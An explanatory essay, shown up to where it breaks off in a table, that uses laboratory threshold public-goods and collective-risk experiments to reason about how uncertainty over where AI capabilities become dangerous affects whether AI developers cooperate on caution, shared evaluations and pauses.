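# Shared capability evaluations and uncertainty about where AI becomes dangerous

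## Thresholds in cooperation games and in AI safety

A threshold public goods game is a game in which a group gains a shared benefit only if its members' total contributions reach a set amount. Economists have studied such games for decades, and climate researchers took them up because parts of the climate seem to have tipping points. An ice sheet, for example, may survive a certain amount of warming and collapse under slightly more, and nobody knows the amount. Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar problem. Their models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, gain abilities with each generation. Some of those abilities could help a person make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and nobody knows at what level of ability a catastrophe becomes a serious possibility. Companies and governments test models partly to find out. If they pooled their results,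 the warning might be precise and early enough for developers to hold back together. Whether it would be depends first on how people behave when they face a threshold, and the evidence on that comes from laboratory experiments.

### The 2008 experiment

In 2008 the evolutionary biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, whose experiment many later ones copy. They put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player chose, without talking to the others, to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and then everyone saw what each player had paid.

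The group had to collect €120 by the end. If it did, the players took home whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability they had known from the start, which was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the last ten. Researchers call this a collective-risk dilemma, a threshold game in which a group that falls short probably or certainly loses most of what its members kept. The players pay to avoid a loss, whereas in the older threshold games they paid to win a prize.

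The target was half of the group's money, so a player who paid €2 every round contributed a fair share and kept €20 if the others did the same.

| Chance of losing everything after a miss | Groups that reached €120 | Average take-home if all pay nothing | Take-home if all pay €20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 | €20 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 | €20 |

Missing the target was reasonable for the groups in the bottom row, because at a 10% risk a group does better by ignoring the target and taking its chances. At 50%, paying and not paying are equally good on average, so the only reason to pay is a dislike of gambling. It is troubling that half of the 90% groups missed the target, because they knew the target and the deadline, they could see each other's payments, and cooperation was worth five times as much as doing nothing.

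Groups did slightly better in later runs. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, repeated the 90% game without mentioning climate, and more than 65% of their 12 groups succeeded.

At a 50% risk the results vary more. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) reports that 5 of 10 groups reached the target, compared with one in Milinski's experiment. In the 2011 version, the computer made the first three payments, €2 per player per round. After those €6, a player who paid nothing more could expect €17 on average, against €20 for continuing to pay their share, so paying was the better choice rather than a tie, as it is in the middle row of the table. Ten groups is also a small sample, and some of the difference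 may be luck.

### Why paying and not paying can both be stable

The standard tool for analysing such games is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Suppose two farmers share a riverbank. Each has €10 and can put up to €5 into a flood wall. If the wall holds, both keep what they have left. If it fails, each loses nine-tenths of it. Both know that a wall costing €6 will hold.

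Suppose each farmer pays €3 and keeps €7. If one cuts the payment to €2, that farmer keeps €8, but the wall fails and the flood leaves only 80 cents. Paying €4 wastes a euro. Neither farmer gains by changing their payment alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Both paying nothing is also an equilibrium. Each then ends up with €1, but a farmer who pays alone cannot reach €6 and ends up poorer.

The 2008 game has the same structure. If nobody else pays, one player's €40 cannot reach the €120 target, so the best reply is to pay nothing too. Now suppose the others have paid enough that the last player can close the remaining gap of *c* euros. That player holds *w* euros and loses everything with probability *p* if the group misses the target. Closing the gap leaves *w* − *c* for certain, while paying nothing leaves (1 − *p*)*w* on average. Closing the gap is therefore at least as good on average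 as paying nothing when *c* ≤ *pw*.

For a player with €40, that ceiling is €36 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 10%. Any split of the €120 in which nobody exceeds the ceiling is an equilibrium, including the even split of €20 each. At a 10% risk no such split exists, because six players paying €4 each raise only €24. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) gives the same €36 ceiling for its version of the game, in which a group that misses the threshold loses 90% of its remaining money for certain.

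This makes a threshold game more hopeful than an ordinary public goods game, where players get back less than a euro for each euro they pay in, so a selfish player always does best by paying nothing. Near a threshold that everyone knows, one missing euro can cost a player nearly everything. The remaining problem is mostly trust, because a player should pay if they expect the others to pay, and otherwise keep the money.

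That changes when the players do not know the threshold. Suppose an engineer tells the farmers that the wall will cost €4, €6 or €8, each equally likely. This is threshold uncertainty: players know the range and odds of the threshold but not its value. If both farmers pay €4, the wall is sure to hold and each keeps €6. If one pays only €2 while the other pays €4, the wall holds two times in three, and the farmer who paid less averages €5.60. Shirking now costs a farmer 40 cents on average. When the farmers knew the threshold, a shirker ended up with at most €1 instead of €7. If the range is wide enough, a farmer does better by shirking, and self-interested players no longer sustain cooperation. The dividing line, as the term is used below, is the width beyond which this happens.

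The ranges in the experiments can be very wide. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) told some groups that the threshold was $120 and others that it was a random whole-dollar amount between $0 and $240, with each amount equally likely.

Ambiguity, where players do not know even the odds of the possible threshold values, is worse again. The engineer can name the three prices but not how likely each one is, so a €6 wall might hold nearly always or almost never, and the farmers cannot work out an average. Dannenberg and colleagues call the case with known odds "risk", a word that is used much more loosely in most writing on AI.

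### Developers, tests and promises

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train models at or near the limit of what any existing model can do. The boundary of this group is unclear. Laws tend to define it by the amount of computing power used to train a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, does the same, but OpenAI's own older safety rules don't depend on a compute threshold. The players in the AI version of the game are these companies and the governments that could regulate them.

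A capability evaluation tests an AI model's abilities, here mainly dangerous ones. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky described the ideal evaluation for weapons. Testers would give determined novices a model and basic equipment, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that has no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use stand-ins, which range from laboratory work with a harmless microbe to written questions about biology. The cheaper stand-ins are more common.

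An if-then commitment is a promise to have stated safeguards in place if a model has a stated capability, and to delay if they are not ready. Karnofsky's main example is the ability to coach a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model can do this must prevent users from getting such help and terrorists from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Karnofsky thought the format suited sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by November 2025, setting out the tests and safeguards they intended to use as their models improved, and the number had more than doubled within the year.

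### How capable a model is, and how much capability is dangerous

How capable a model is and how much capability is dangerous are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Even if a test proved that a model answers virology questions better than most virologists, it would not settle whether an amateur using the model could make a pathogen. That also depends on laboratory skill and on whether the firms that synthesise DNA screen their orders. Karnofsky points out that tight enough restrictions on materials could make such weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. So the level at which capability becomes dangerous can change without any change in the models.

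Players in the laboratory games see exactly how much money is in the account after every round, though they may not know how much they need. AI developers are unsure both how capable their systems are and how capable a system has to be before it is dangerous.

In August 2026, OpenAI was unsure whether one of its models had crossed a reasonably clear threshold. The company's safety rules define a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which a model reaches if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them with no human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached this level.

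In biology, a model's danger is harder to judge than its knowledge. In February, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The quick tests measured knowledge well enough but could not show how much harm an amateur would do with it.

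The same confusion affects the word "threshold". The danger threshold is the level of AI capability at which catastrophic harm becomes a serious possibility. It is a fact about the world, and nobody knows where it lies. A capability threshold is a level of capability that a developer or lawmaker specifies as requiring a response. OpenAI's Critical level is one example. Another, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts this threshold as met if its models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. People can try to measure a doubling, but there is no reason to think the world is safe at 1.9 times the old pace and in peril at 2.1.

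A company can also change its own threshold. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on May 26, 2026, though the point at which AI becomes dangerous presumably did not change.

Careful developers deliberately set their capability thresholds low. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that safeguards take effect when tests suggest a capability is near, before it is clearly present. The capability threshold is then a guess at the danger threshold minus a margin. If the guess is too high by more than the margin, a company can keep its promise and still act too late.

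### What counts as a contribution

In the AI case, a contribution is whatever a developer gives up to lower the shared risk, which mostly means delay, safeguards and spending on security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives figures for some of these. After the finding about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was still holding back its largest planned training run in mid-August. Its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and the company said the move to better isolated computers brought "great cost and delays".

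The required total, €120 in the 2008 game, corresponds to the amount of caution needed to keep the world out of danger. Developers must slow down sooner and spend more if danger begins at a lower level of capability, so if they don't know where it begins, they don't know how much caution is enough.

The comparison is inexact in places. Good security protects a company's trade secrets as well as the public, so part of that spending is not a sacrifice. In the 2008 game, one player's €4 made up for another's €0, but one developer's caution may not make up for another's lack of it. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This argument was convenient for a company that was dropping a promise to act regardless of its rivals, but it is hard to dispute for misuse at least. An attacker needs only one badly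 guarded model, so in this respect AI developers have a harder game than Milinski's students did.

*Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) showed that the shape of the risk curve strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible. So the laboratory results carry over to AI only if AI has a danger threshold, or at least a fairly narrow band of capability in which danger rises steeply.

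## Why an uncertain threshold breaks cooperation

If AI has a danger threshold but nobody knows where it is, shirking becomes advantageous once the range of possible thresholds is wide enough, as with the flood wall. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) calculates how wide the range can be before that happens and tests the answer on students.

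### The model

Their model has *N* identical countries, each of which can cut greenhouse gas emissions in two ways. Technology A is ordinary, cheap abatement and costs *cA* per unit. Technology B, which Barrett and Dannenberg think of as removing carbon dioxide from the air, costs more, at *cB* per unit. Each country can use only a limited amount of either.

Every unit that any country cuts gives every country a small benefit *b*, because slower warming is good for all of them. The model assumes that *cB* > *bN* > *cA* > *b*. A cheap unit, cut with technology A, therefore costs a country more than that country gains, but less than all *N* countries gain together. Every country would be better off if they all used technology A to the full, but each does best by cutting nothing, which makes this a prisoners' dilemma. An expensive unit, cut with technology B, costs more than all the countries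 gain together, so if gradual warming were the only problem, no country should use technology B.

The threshold changes this, because every country suffers a loss *X* if total cuts fall short of it, and the cheap technology alone can't get the group past it. The countries know only that the threshold lies between *Qmin* and *Qmax*, with every value equally likely. Their chance of avoiding the loss therefore rises linearly, from zero if total cuts equal *Qmin* to 100% if they equal *Qmax*.

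Is full safety worth the price to the group? To be certain of it, the countries need *Qmax* units. If *qA* is the most that one country can cut with technology A, the cheap technology supplies *N* × *qA* of these units and the rest must be expensive. Each expensive unit costs *cB* and gives *bN* back to the group, so its net cost is *cB* − *bN*. With the bill split evenly, full safety is worth having if

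*X* ≥ (*cB* − *bN*)(*Qmax* − *N* × *qA*) / *N*

Now take a single country. The others have all done their share of *Qmax*, and this one is deciding whether to pay for its last expensive unit. If it doesn't, it saves *cB* and gives up the benefit *b*. It also leaves the group one unit short of certain safety. Since every value in the range is equally likely, the chance that this one unit decides the outcome is 1 divided by the width of the range, *Qmax* − *Qmin*. The country therefore pays, if it cares only about its own average result, when *X* / (*Qmax* − *Qmin*) is at least *cB* − *b*. Rearranged, that is

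*X* ≥ (*cB* − *b*)(*Qmax* − *Qmin*)

The calculation is the same for each expensive unit within the range, so a country that would pay for the last one would pay for its whole share. When the condition holds, everyone doing their share is a Nash equilibrium. Doing nothing is also an equilibrium, as it was in the 2008 game, so the countries still have to trust one another. When the condition fails, doing nothing is the only equilibrium.

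Dividing both sides by *cB* − *b* shows that the condition holds exactly when the range of uncertainty is at most *X* / (*cB* − *b*) wide.

A unit that might avert disaster protects all *N* countries, but the country paying for it considers only its own loss, *X*. This hardly matters when everyone knows the threshold, because a missing unit makes disaster certain and a country's own loss is reason enough to pay. When the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, each unit reduces the chance of disaster only slightly, and the benefit to the country paying may be less than the unit's cost.

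### The dividing line in numbers

In the experiment, ten players contributed poker chips. Each had €11 to buy up to ten cheap chips at 10 cents and up to ten expensive ones at €1. Each chip contributed paid every player 5 cents. If the group fell short of the threshold, each player lost €15. Each player also received a separate €20 so that nobody would lose money overall. So *X* = 15, *cB* = 1 and *b* = 0.05, and the dividing line is 15 / 0.95, or 15.8 chips.

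If the threshold lies between 145 and 155 chips, the last chip has a one-in-ten chance of making the difference. It reduces the average loss by €1.50 for a net cost of 95 cents, so a selfish player buys it. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, the chance is one in twenty and the chip reduces the average loss by only 75 cents, so the player keeps the euro instead of buying it.

In that second case, if all ten players contribute 16 chips, the group reaches 160 and is safe, and each player ends up with €12 (€4 unspent and €8 from the group's chips). If one player instead contributes only the ten cheap chips, the total drops to 154. That leaves a 30% chance of losing €15, but the player saves €6 and averages €13.20. If all ten players reason this way, the group collects 100 chips, disaster is certain and each player ends up with nothing.

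Even when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the group as a whole is clearly better off guaranteeing safety. This takes 100 expensive chips at a net cost to the group of 50 cents each, or €5 per player, which is less than the €15 each player would otherwise lose.

Doubling the loss to €30 moves the dividing line to 31.6 chips. A player buys the last chip when it averts at least 95 cents:

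| Possible thresholds | Width | Average loss the last chip averts if *X* = €15 | If *X* = €30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 to 155 | 10 | €1.50 | €3.00 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | €0.75 | €1.50 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | €0.50 | €1.00 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | €0.15 | €0.30 |

At the higher stake, cooperation is sustainable when the range is 20 chips wide and barely sustainable when it is 30 chips wide. Neither range could sustain it at the lower stake. The widest range would need a loss of €95.

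How much uncertainty players can tolerate depends on how much each stands to lose and on the cost of the last unit of effort. Doubling the possible loss would double the dividing line, and so would halving the net cost of an expensive chip. The dividing line of 15.8 chips around an average of 150 is therefore not a general rule that people can cope with uncertainty of about 10%.

Barrett and Dannenberg kept the loss at €15 throughout, so the figures in the €30 column are calculated and were not tested in their experiment. Other research gives these figures some support. Barrett and Dannenberg's table of earlier experiments lists one by McBride in which uncertainty tended to reduce contributions when the public good was worth little. *Sharing Information and Threshold Ambiguity in Public Bads Prevention* (Tawhidul, Tanaka and Kotani, 2025) describes McBride's theory as allowing that more uncertainty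 can raise contributions if the good is valuable enough.

### What 500 students did

Barrett and Dannenberg ran five versions of the game at the University of Magdeburg, with 100 students in ten groups for each version. The average threshold was always 150 chips, and only the width of the range of possible thresholds changed. Players practised five times with changing partners and then played once for real. Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. Where the threshold was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel determined it at the end.

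| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Average group contribution | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 151 chips | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 154 chips | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 117 chips | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 113 chips | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 77 chips | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. No group in the third or fourth row had any chance. One group in the last row reached the range and reduced the probability of catastrophe to 93%.

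The fall from 154 chips to 117 is striking because the two groups of players faced nearly the same problem. Ten more chips of uncertainty turned a game that people mostly handled well into one that they always lost. But the experiment does not show that the break comes at 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg tested only widths of 10 and 20, so a break at 12 or 18 would fit the results equally well.

Behaviour also changed less sharply than the count of catastrophes suggests. The best group in the third row collected 139 chips, one short of the bottom of its range. In theory, every group past the dividing line should have given nothing, but they all gave something. Many players gave exactly their ten cheap chips, which some explained as a compromise between the group's interest and their own. Contributions dropped near the line and kept falling as the range widened beyond it. The model doesn't explain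 this further decline, because a selfish player's best choice was to give nothing in all three cases.

Some of the trouble in the second row may have come from difficulty coordinating rather than selfishness. Ten players can't split 155 chips evenly, so half had to give 16 and half 15, and they could only settle who would give more by reading one another's pledges.

As uncertainty about the threshold grew, the average pledge rose slightly, from 14.7 chips to 15.8, while the average contribution fell by about half, from 15.1 to 7.7. When Barrett and Dannenberg asked players why they had pledged what they did, 71% of those who knew the threshold said they wanted to signal what they would really give or to create trust. Among players facing the widest range of possible thresholds, 66% said they had been trying to get others to contribute.

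Players' general trust in others was similar in every version, with 21% to 29% saying they trusted others "very much". But 47% of players who knew the threshold said they had trusted their fellow players "very much" to keep their pledges, compared with only 10% in the widest range. Strong feelings of betrayal were most common just past the dividing line, at 30%, and fell to 16% in the widest range. Barrett and Dannenberg suspect that these last players had not expected anything better.

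The students' attitudes to risk made no visible difference either. Players in the model care only about their average payoff, whereas most of the students were risk-averse. But the risk-averse students did not contribute more than the others.

### Uncertainty about the damage does much less harm

The first and last rows of that table come from an earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Barrett and Dannenberg compared the effects of uncertainty about the threshold and uncertainty about the loss. Of the 400 students, 100 knew both the threshold and the loss. Another 100 knew the threshold but not the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. A third group knew the loss, but knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips. The last group knew neither.

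All ten groups that were unsure only about the loss avoided catastrophe. They averaged 156 chips, slightly more than the groups that knew both the threshold and the loss. Eight of those fully informed groups succeeded, and in each of the two that failed, one player had given far less than they had pledged. Groups averaged 77 chips when only the threshold was uncertain and 80 when both were. Four of those twenty groups contributed enough to have some chance of avoiding catastrophe, never better than one in five, but all four failed when the wheel was spun.

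The model explains the contrast. If everyone knows that the threshold is 150, a player who holds back the last chip needed is certain to cause the loss, and it makes little difference whether that loss will be €12 or €18. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, was nearly twice the €5.25 that a player could save by contributing nothing while the others contributed. When the threshold is uncertain, each chip only makes the loss a little less likely.

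This result suggests that agreement on where danger begins would do more for cooperation on AI than agreement on how bad a catastrophe would be, which people spend a great deal of effort disputing. However, €10 to €20 is a narrow range compared with the disagreement about AI, where some people expect extinction and others expect nothing worse than ordinary accidents. A player who puts *X* near zero has no reason to pay, however well they know the threshold. In the 2008 experiment, the groups that faced only a 10% risk all missed their threshold, even though they knew exactly where it was.

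An uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested the same game without the catastrophe, leaving only the 5 cents per chip. Groups gave an average of 49 chips, compared with 77 when the threshold for catastrophe lay somewhere between 100 and 200. A selfish player should give nothing in either game. People gave 28 more chips under the uncertain threat, but the average was still well below 100, the lowest possible threshold.

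### When players do not even know the odds

Ambiguity rules out the calculation behind the dividing line, because a player can't work out the chance that one more chip will be decisive.

Dannenberg and colleagues created ambiguity in the laboratory by asking a student in another room to distribute 52 balls over 13 columns on a sheet of paper, in any pattern. The student didn't know what this was for. The columns stood for thresholds from €0 to €240 in steps of €20, and at the end of the session someone set the threshold by drawing a ball from a bag filled according to the sheet. Even the experimenters did not know the odds while the others played. In a second version, the players knew that every threshold had four balls, and in a third the threshold was fixed at €120. The rest of the design followed the 2008 game.

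Groups that knew the threshold contributed €121 on average, and all succeeded. The average was €101 for groups with known odds and €83 for groups facing ambiguity. Only two of the ten groups with known odds gave enough to meet a threshold of €120, and none of the groups facing ambiguity did. Totals also varied more under ambiguity, ranging from €26 to €118, compared with €120 to €126 when groups knew the threshold.

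The fall from €121 to €101 is not really a failure of cooperation. The threshold could be as high as €240, which was all the money the players had, so guaranteeing safety would have left them with nothing to protect. Dannenberg and colleagues calculated that a group with known odds did best on average by contributing €100 and accepting a 54% chance of missing the threshold. The groups came very close to that amount and contributed much more than selfish players should have, since no equilibrium in the one-shot version of the game exceeded €40. Perhaps the ten rounds helped, because players could give a little, see whether others did the same, and carry on, which was impossible in Barrett and Dannenberg's single round.

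Those averages don't clearly show that ambiguity is worse for cooperation than known odds. Both uncertain versions differed significantly from the certain one, but each had only ten groups, so the gap between €101 and €83 could be due to chance.

Other experiments don't settle it. In *Experimental evidence of common pool resource use in the presence of uncertainty* (Ahsanuzzaman, Palm-Forster and Suter, 2022), 318 students took tokens from a shared pool that collapsed if a group of six took too many. When players could not talk, they overshot a known limit 23% of the time, an uncertain limit with known odds 62% of the time, and an uncertain limit with unknown odds 55% of the time. Players did not take or earn significantly different amounts in the two uncertain cases. The paper concludes that better information about the odds may be useful only if it identifies the threshold with certainty.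 That is probably too pessimistic, because the experiment did not test a narrower range, and Barrett and Dannenberg's players coped fairly well with a range of ten chips. A minute and a half of text chat before each decision cut overshooting to 45% with known odds and 36% with unknown odds.

Tawhidul and colleagues found a stranger pattern among 400 students playing in groups of five. In each round, a group was safe if the number of players who refused to cooperate did not exceed a limit. When everyone knew that the limit was two, 42% of choices were cooperative. That fell to 32% when the limit was one, two or three with unknown odds, but rose to 44% when it was anything from zero to four. They attribute the recovery to players wanting to avoid regret. If the limit might be four, a single cooperator could save the group, and players would hate to have been the one who didn't. This may be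 right, but their experiment did not test it, and most problems people worry about could not be solved by one volunteer.

Uncertainty about where the threshold lies does large, repeatable damage to cooperation. The damage may be greater when people also don't know how likely each possible threshold is, but there is little evidence for this.

### Early payments and later ones

Dannenberg and colleagues also looked for early signs of which groups would do well. Players proposed a target for the group before the first round, but under ambiguity these proposals barely predicted what followed (a correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match). The amount a group paid in the first round predicted its total later payments much better, with a correlation of 0.78 under ambiguity and 0.72 with known odds. Under ambiguity, the group that finished lowest, with €26, had paid €6 in the first round,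 and the group that finished highest, with €118, had paid €14.

Dannenberg and colleagues interpret this as the effect of credible commitment. Unlike a proposal, a payment costs money, so it shows the others that someone in the group is serious. The players' own accounts fit this reading and suggest that people facing an unclear danger respond to what others give. Under ambiguity, 40% said they had given less than they planned because others gave little, compared with 25% when they knew the odds and 3% when they knew the threshold.

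But the experiment did not control how much each group paid in the first round. A group with several generous members will pay more in that round and in the nine that follow, even if no member influences another. In the uncertain games, after allowing for the proposals, each extra euro in the first round went with about €5.65 more over the rest of the game. If groups had simply kept paying at their first-round rate, each extra euro would have gone with €9 more. The figures are therefore compatible with strong imitation or none, and an experimenter would have to control first-round payments to tell which is right.

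If the imitation is real, it matters for AI companies, whose published promises resemble the pledges and proposals in these games. OpenAI's two-week pause in training was more like a first-round payment, because the company made a sacrifice its rivals could see.

### Which kind of uncertainty AI developers face

AI developers face ambiguity as these experiments define it, because they do not know the odds of where the danger threshold lies. The students could trust their odds because a wheel or a bag of balls produced them. No such device sets the danger threshold for AI, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate frequencies. Experts can give very different probabilities, and none can show that the others are wrong.

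Uncertainty about where AI becomes dangerous is arguably worse than what the players in Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment faced. They didn't know the odds, but they had a complete list of the possible thresholds and knew exactly what they would lose. Climate negotiators have at least some of this information. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that gives a very wide range for the polar ice sheets' critical threshold, between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Dangerous AI capability has no agreed unit of measurement, let alone an agreed range for the threshold.

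Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024), in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, separate ambiguity from a third condition, in which people can't list the events that might happen. They studied it with an online game about a settlement on Mars, where random events damaged the shared equipment and new players did not know what kinds of event to expect. Groups that survived had more public-spirited members and talked more. The experiment had 33 groups and no comparison game without surprises, so it can't show how much harm the surprises did. AI developers probably face a mixture of the two conditions. They can list some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and will have missed others.

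The dividing line can still be useful here if it is restated as a probability. With a €15 loss and a net cost of 95 cents, a selfish player pays for the last chip only if it has at least a 6.3% chance of being decisive. A developer could apply the same test to a month of delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the month costs the company $1 billion, net of any benefits, and that a catastrophe would cost it $50 billion. Self-interest then favours the delay only if that month has at least a 2% chance of being decisive. If the delay needed could be anything up to ten years, with all lengths equally likely, each month has a 0.8% chance and the company would not delay. If the company could narrow the possibilities to a two-year range, each month in that range would have a 4% chance, and waiting would be worth it provided the others waited too.

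Under ambiguity, each developer makes this calculation with its own odds. One that believes the danger is far off will put the chance close to zero and see no reason to wait, even if its rivals have all concluded the opposite. Their caution often can't offset its decision to go ahead, so the most optimistic developer may decide the outcome. Shared test results could therefore help by narrowing the range and by bringing the developers' guesses closer together. Hurlstone and colleagues have tested whether warnings that arrive during play can narrow the range.

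A severe enough catastrophe would also move the dividing line, so that players would hold back under wider uncertainty, but *X* is only the loss to the player who decides. A company can't lose more than it is worth, however many people die, and it may believe that falling behind its rivals would cost it nearly as much. Even the risk of human extinction may therefore not be enough to make a company hold back when the threshold is very uncertain, though some would say it is enough for any amount of uncertainty. The people who run the company also have their own lives at stake, which should give them some reason to hold back. A government has its whole population to lose, so on this reasoning it should hold back under much wider uncertainty than a company would. It can also give companies more reason to hold back by penalising those that don't.

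## Whether a warning during the game restores cooperation

Barrett and Dannenberg's players faced the same uncertainty throughout and chose their contributions once. A real warning would reach people who had already spent time not knowing where the danger was. By then they might have settled into giving little, or stopped trusting one another. Hurlstone and colleagues designed their 2025 experiment to test whether a warning can still restore cooperation at that stage.

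### A surprise before the sixth round

The 240 players were recruited at the University of Western Australia and divided into 40 groups of six. The rules came from the 2008 game. Each player had $40, and any group that missed the threshold was certain to lose 90% of its remaining money. Before rounds 1 and 6, every player proposed a group total and pledged an amount of their own. Neither was binding.

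Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other thirty knew at the start only that it was between $0 and $240. Just before round 6, without notice, the experimenters told ten of these thirty groups that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and another ten that it was between $108 and $132. Every range was centred on $120, so the warning changed only how sure the players could be.

| What the group knew | Average total | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
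|---|---|---|---|
| $120 exactly | $119 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 | 42% |
| $84 to $156 from round 6 | $109 | 4 of 10 | 38% |
| $108 to $132 from round 6 | $124 | 7 of 10 | 61% |

The third column shows how many groups would have been safe if the threshold had been $120. The last column uses the range each group faced at the end. For example, a group that gave $126 when the threshold was between $108 and $132 was three-quarters of the way up the range, so it had a 75% chance of being safe.

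The precise warning made people pay more. Payments jumped in round 6 and then declined slowly, and over the last five rounds they were significantly higher than in the groups with no warning (p = 0.002). The vaguer warning had no significant effect on payments (p = 0.224), although it may have stopped them from declining as they did in the unwarned groups.

It is less clear that the precise warning prevented catastrophes. Neither the rise from three successful groups to seven (p = 0.179) nor the rise in the average chance of avoiding catastrophe from 42% to 61% (p = 0.162) was statistically significant. Luck alone would produce differences at least that large about one time in six. Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge that ten groups per version were too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. The effect is probably real, since the groups did pay more and paying more makes a group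 safer, but its size is very uncertain.

A narrower range of possible thresholds changes a group's odds even if nobody pays more. A group that gives $101 has a 42% chance of reaching the threshold if it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, and no chance if it is at least $108. This is how the groups with the vaguer warning could give $8 more than the unwarned groups and still have slightly worse odds. The narrower range helps groups that give more than $120. The $124 that groups gave after the precise warning would have meant a 52% chance under the original range, so only about half of the rise from 42% to 61% came from larger payments.

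### Why groups aimed at the middle of the range

Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning reached $132, which would have guaranteed their safety. Reaching $132 would have cost each player $22, compared with $20 for reaching $120. Players in a group that stops at $120 keep $20 half the time and $2 the other half, an average of $11, while players in a group that reaches $132 always keep $18. Yet the players' proposals stayed close to $120, even though proposing $132 cost nothing.

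Self-interest explains part of the shortfall in payments. Suppose everyone is on course to give $22, and one player gives $20 instead. That player saves $2 but now has a one-in-twelve chance of losing $18 of the remaining $20, an average loss of $1.50. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that self-interested players facing this range would settle at a total of about $125, close to the $124 that groups actually gave. Full safety would have been in each player's own interest only if the range had been no more than about $17 wide, but it was $24 wide.

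But self-interest doesn't explain the proposals, since even a selfish player wants the others to aim high. It doesn't favour a total of $120 either. If the other five players each give $20, the sixth earns $11.25 on average by giving $22 and $11 by giving $20.

More likely, $120 was an obvious number and the players had already settled on it. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, an earlier version of their study of ambiguity, point out that €120 was the midpoint of the possible thresholds and the total if everyone paid €2 a round. Proposals were close to €120 in all five versions of their game. It was a sensible target at that stage, because with every threshold from €0 to €240 equally likely, paying €2 a round earned a player €11.70 on average, compared with €12 for the best possible plan.

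In the 2025 game, the precise warning made $120 a poor target, but it was still the obvious one, and the average proposal hardly changed between round 1 and round 6. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's 2014 game had no earlier target, and they proposed safe amounts. When the threshold was between 145 and 155 chips, their average proposal was 158 and the most common was 160, which ten people can split evenly. This suggests that habit kept the 2025 groups from raising their proposals, though the comparison is imperfect because full safety was in each player's own interest in the 2014 game.

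### When the threshold turns out to be nearer

A warning can also reveal that danger begins sooner than people thought, so avoiding it will take more effort. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in 2026, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. They recruited 750 people online and put them into 150 groups of five, with 25 groups playing each of six versions of the game. Each player had 40 tokens, worth 50 pence apiece, and the rules were otherwise nearly the same.

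Fifty groups started the game believing that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens. Before round 6, half of them learned that it was now between 135 and 165, and the other half that it was between 145 and 155. For both halves, the expected threshold rose from 100 tokens to 150, or from half of the group's money to three-quarters.

In the second half of the game, the warned groups paid significantly more than both the groups that faced a range of 50 to 150 throughout and the groups that faced 100 to 200 from the beginning (p < 0.001 in each case). But they had paid less than the 100-to-200 groups in the first half, so the extra payments only brought their totals level with those of the 100-to-200 groups.

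| What the group knew | Groups that gave at least 150 tokens |
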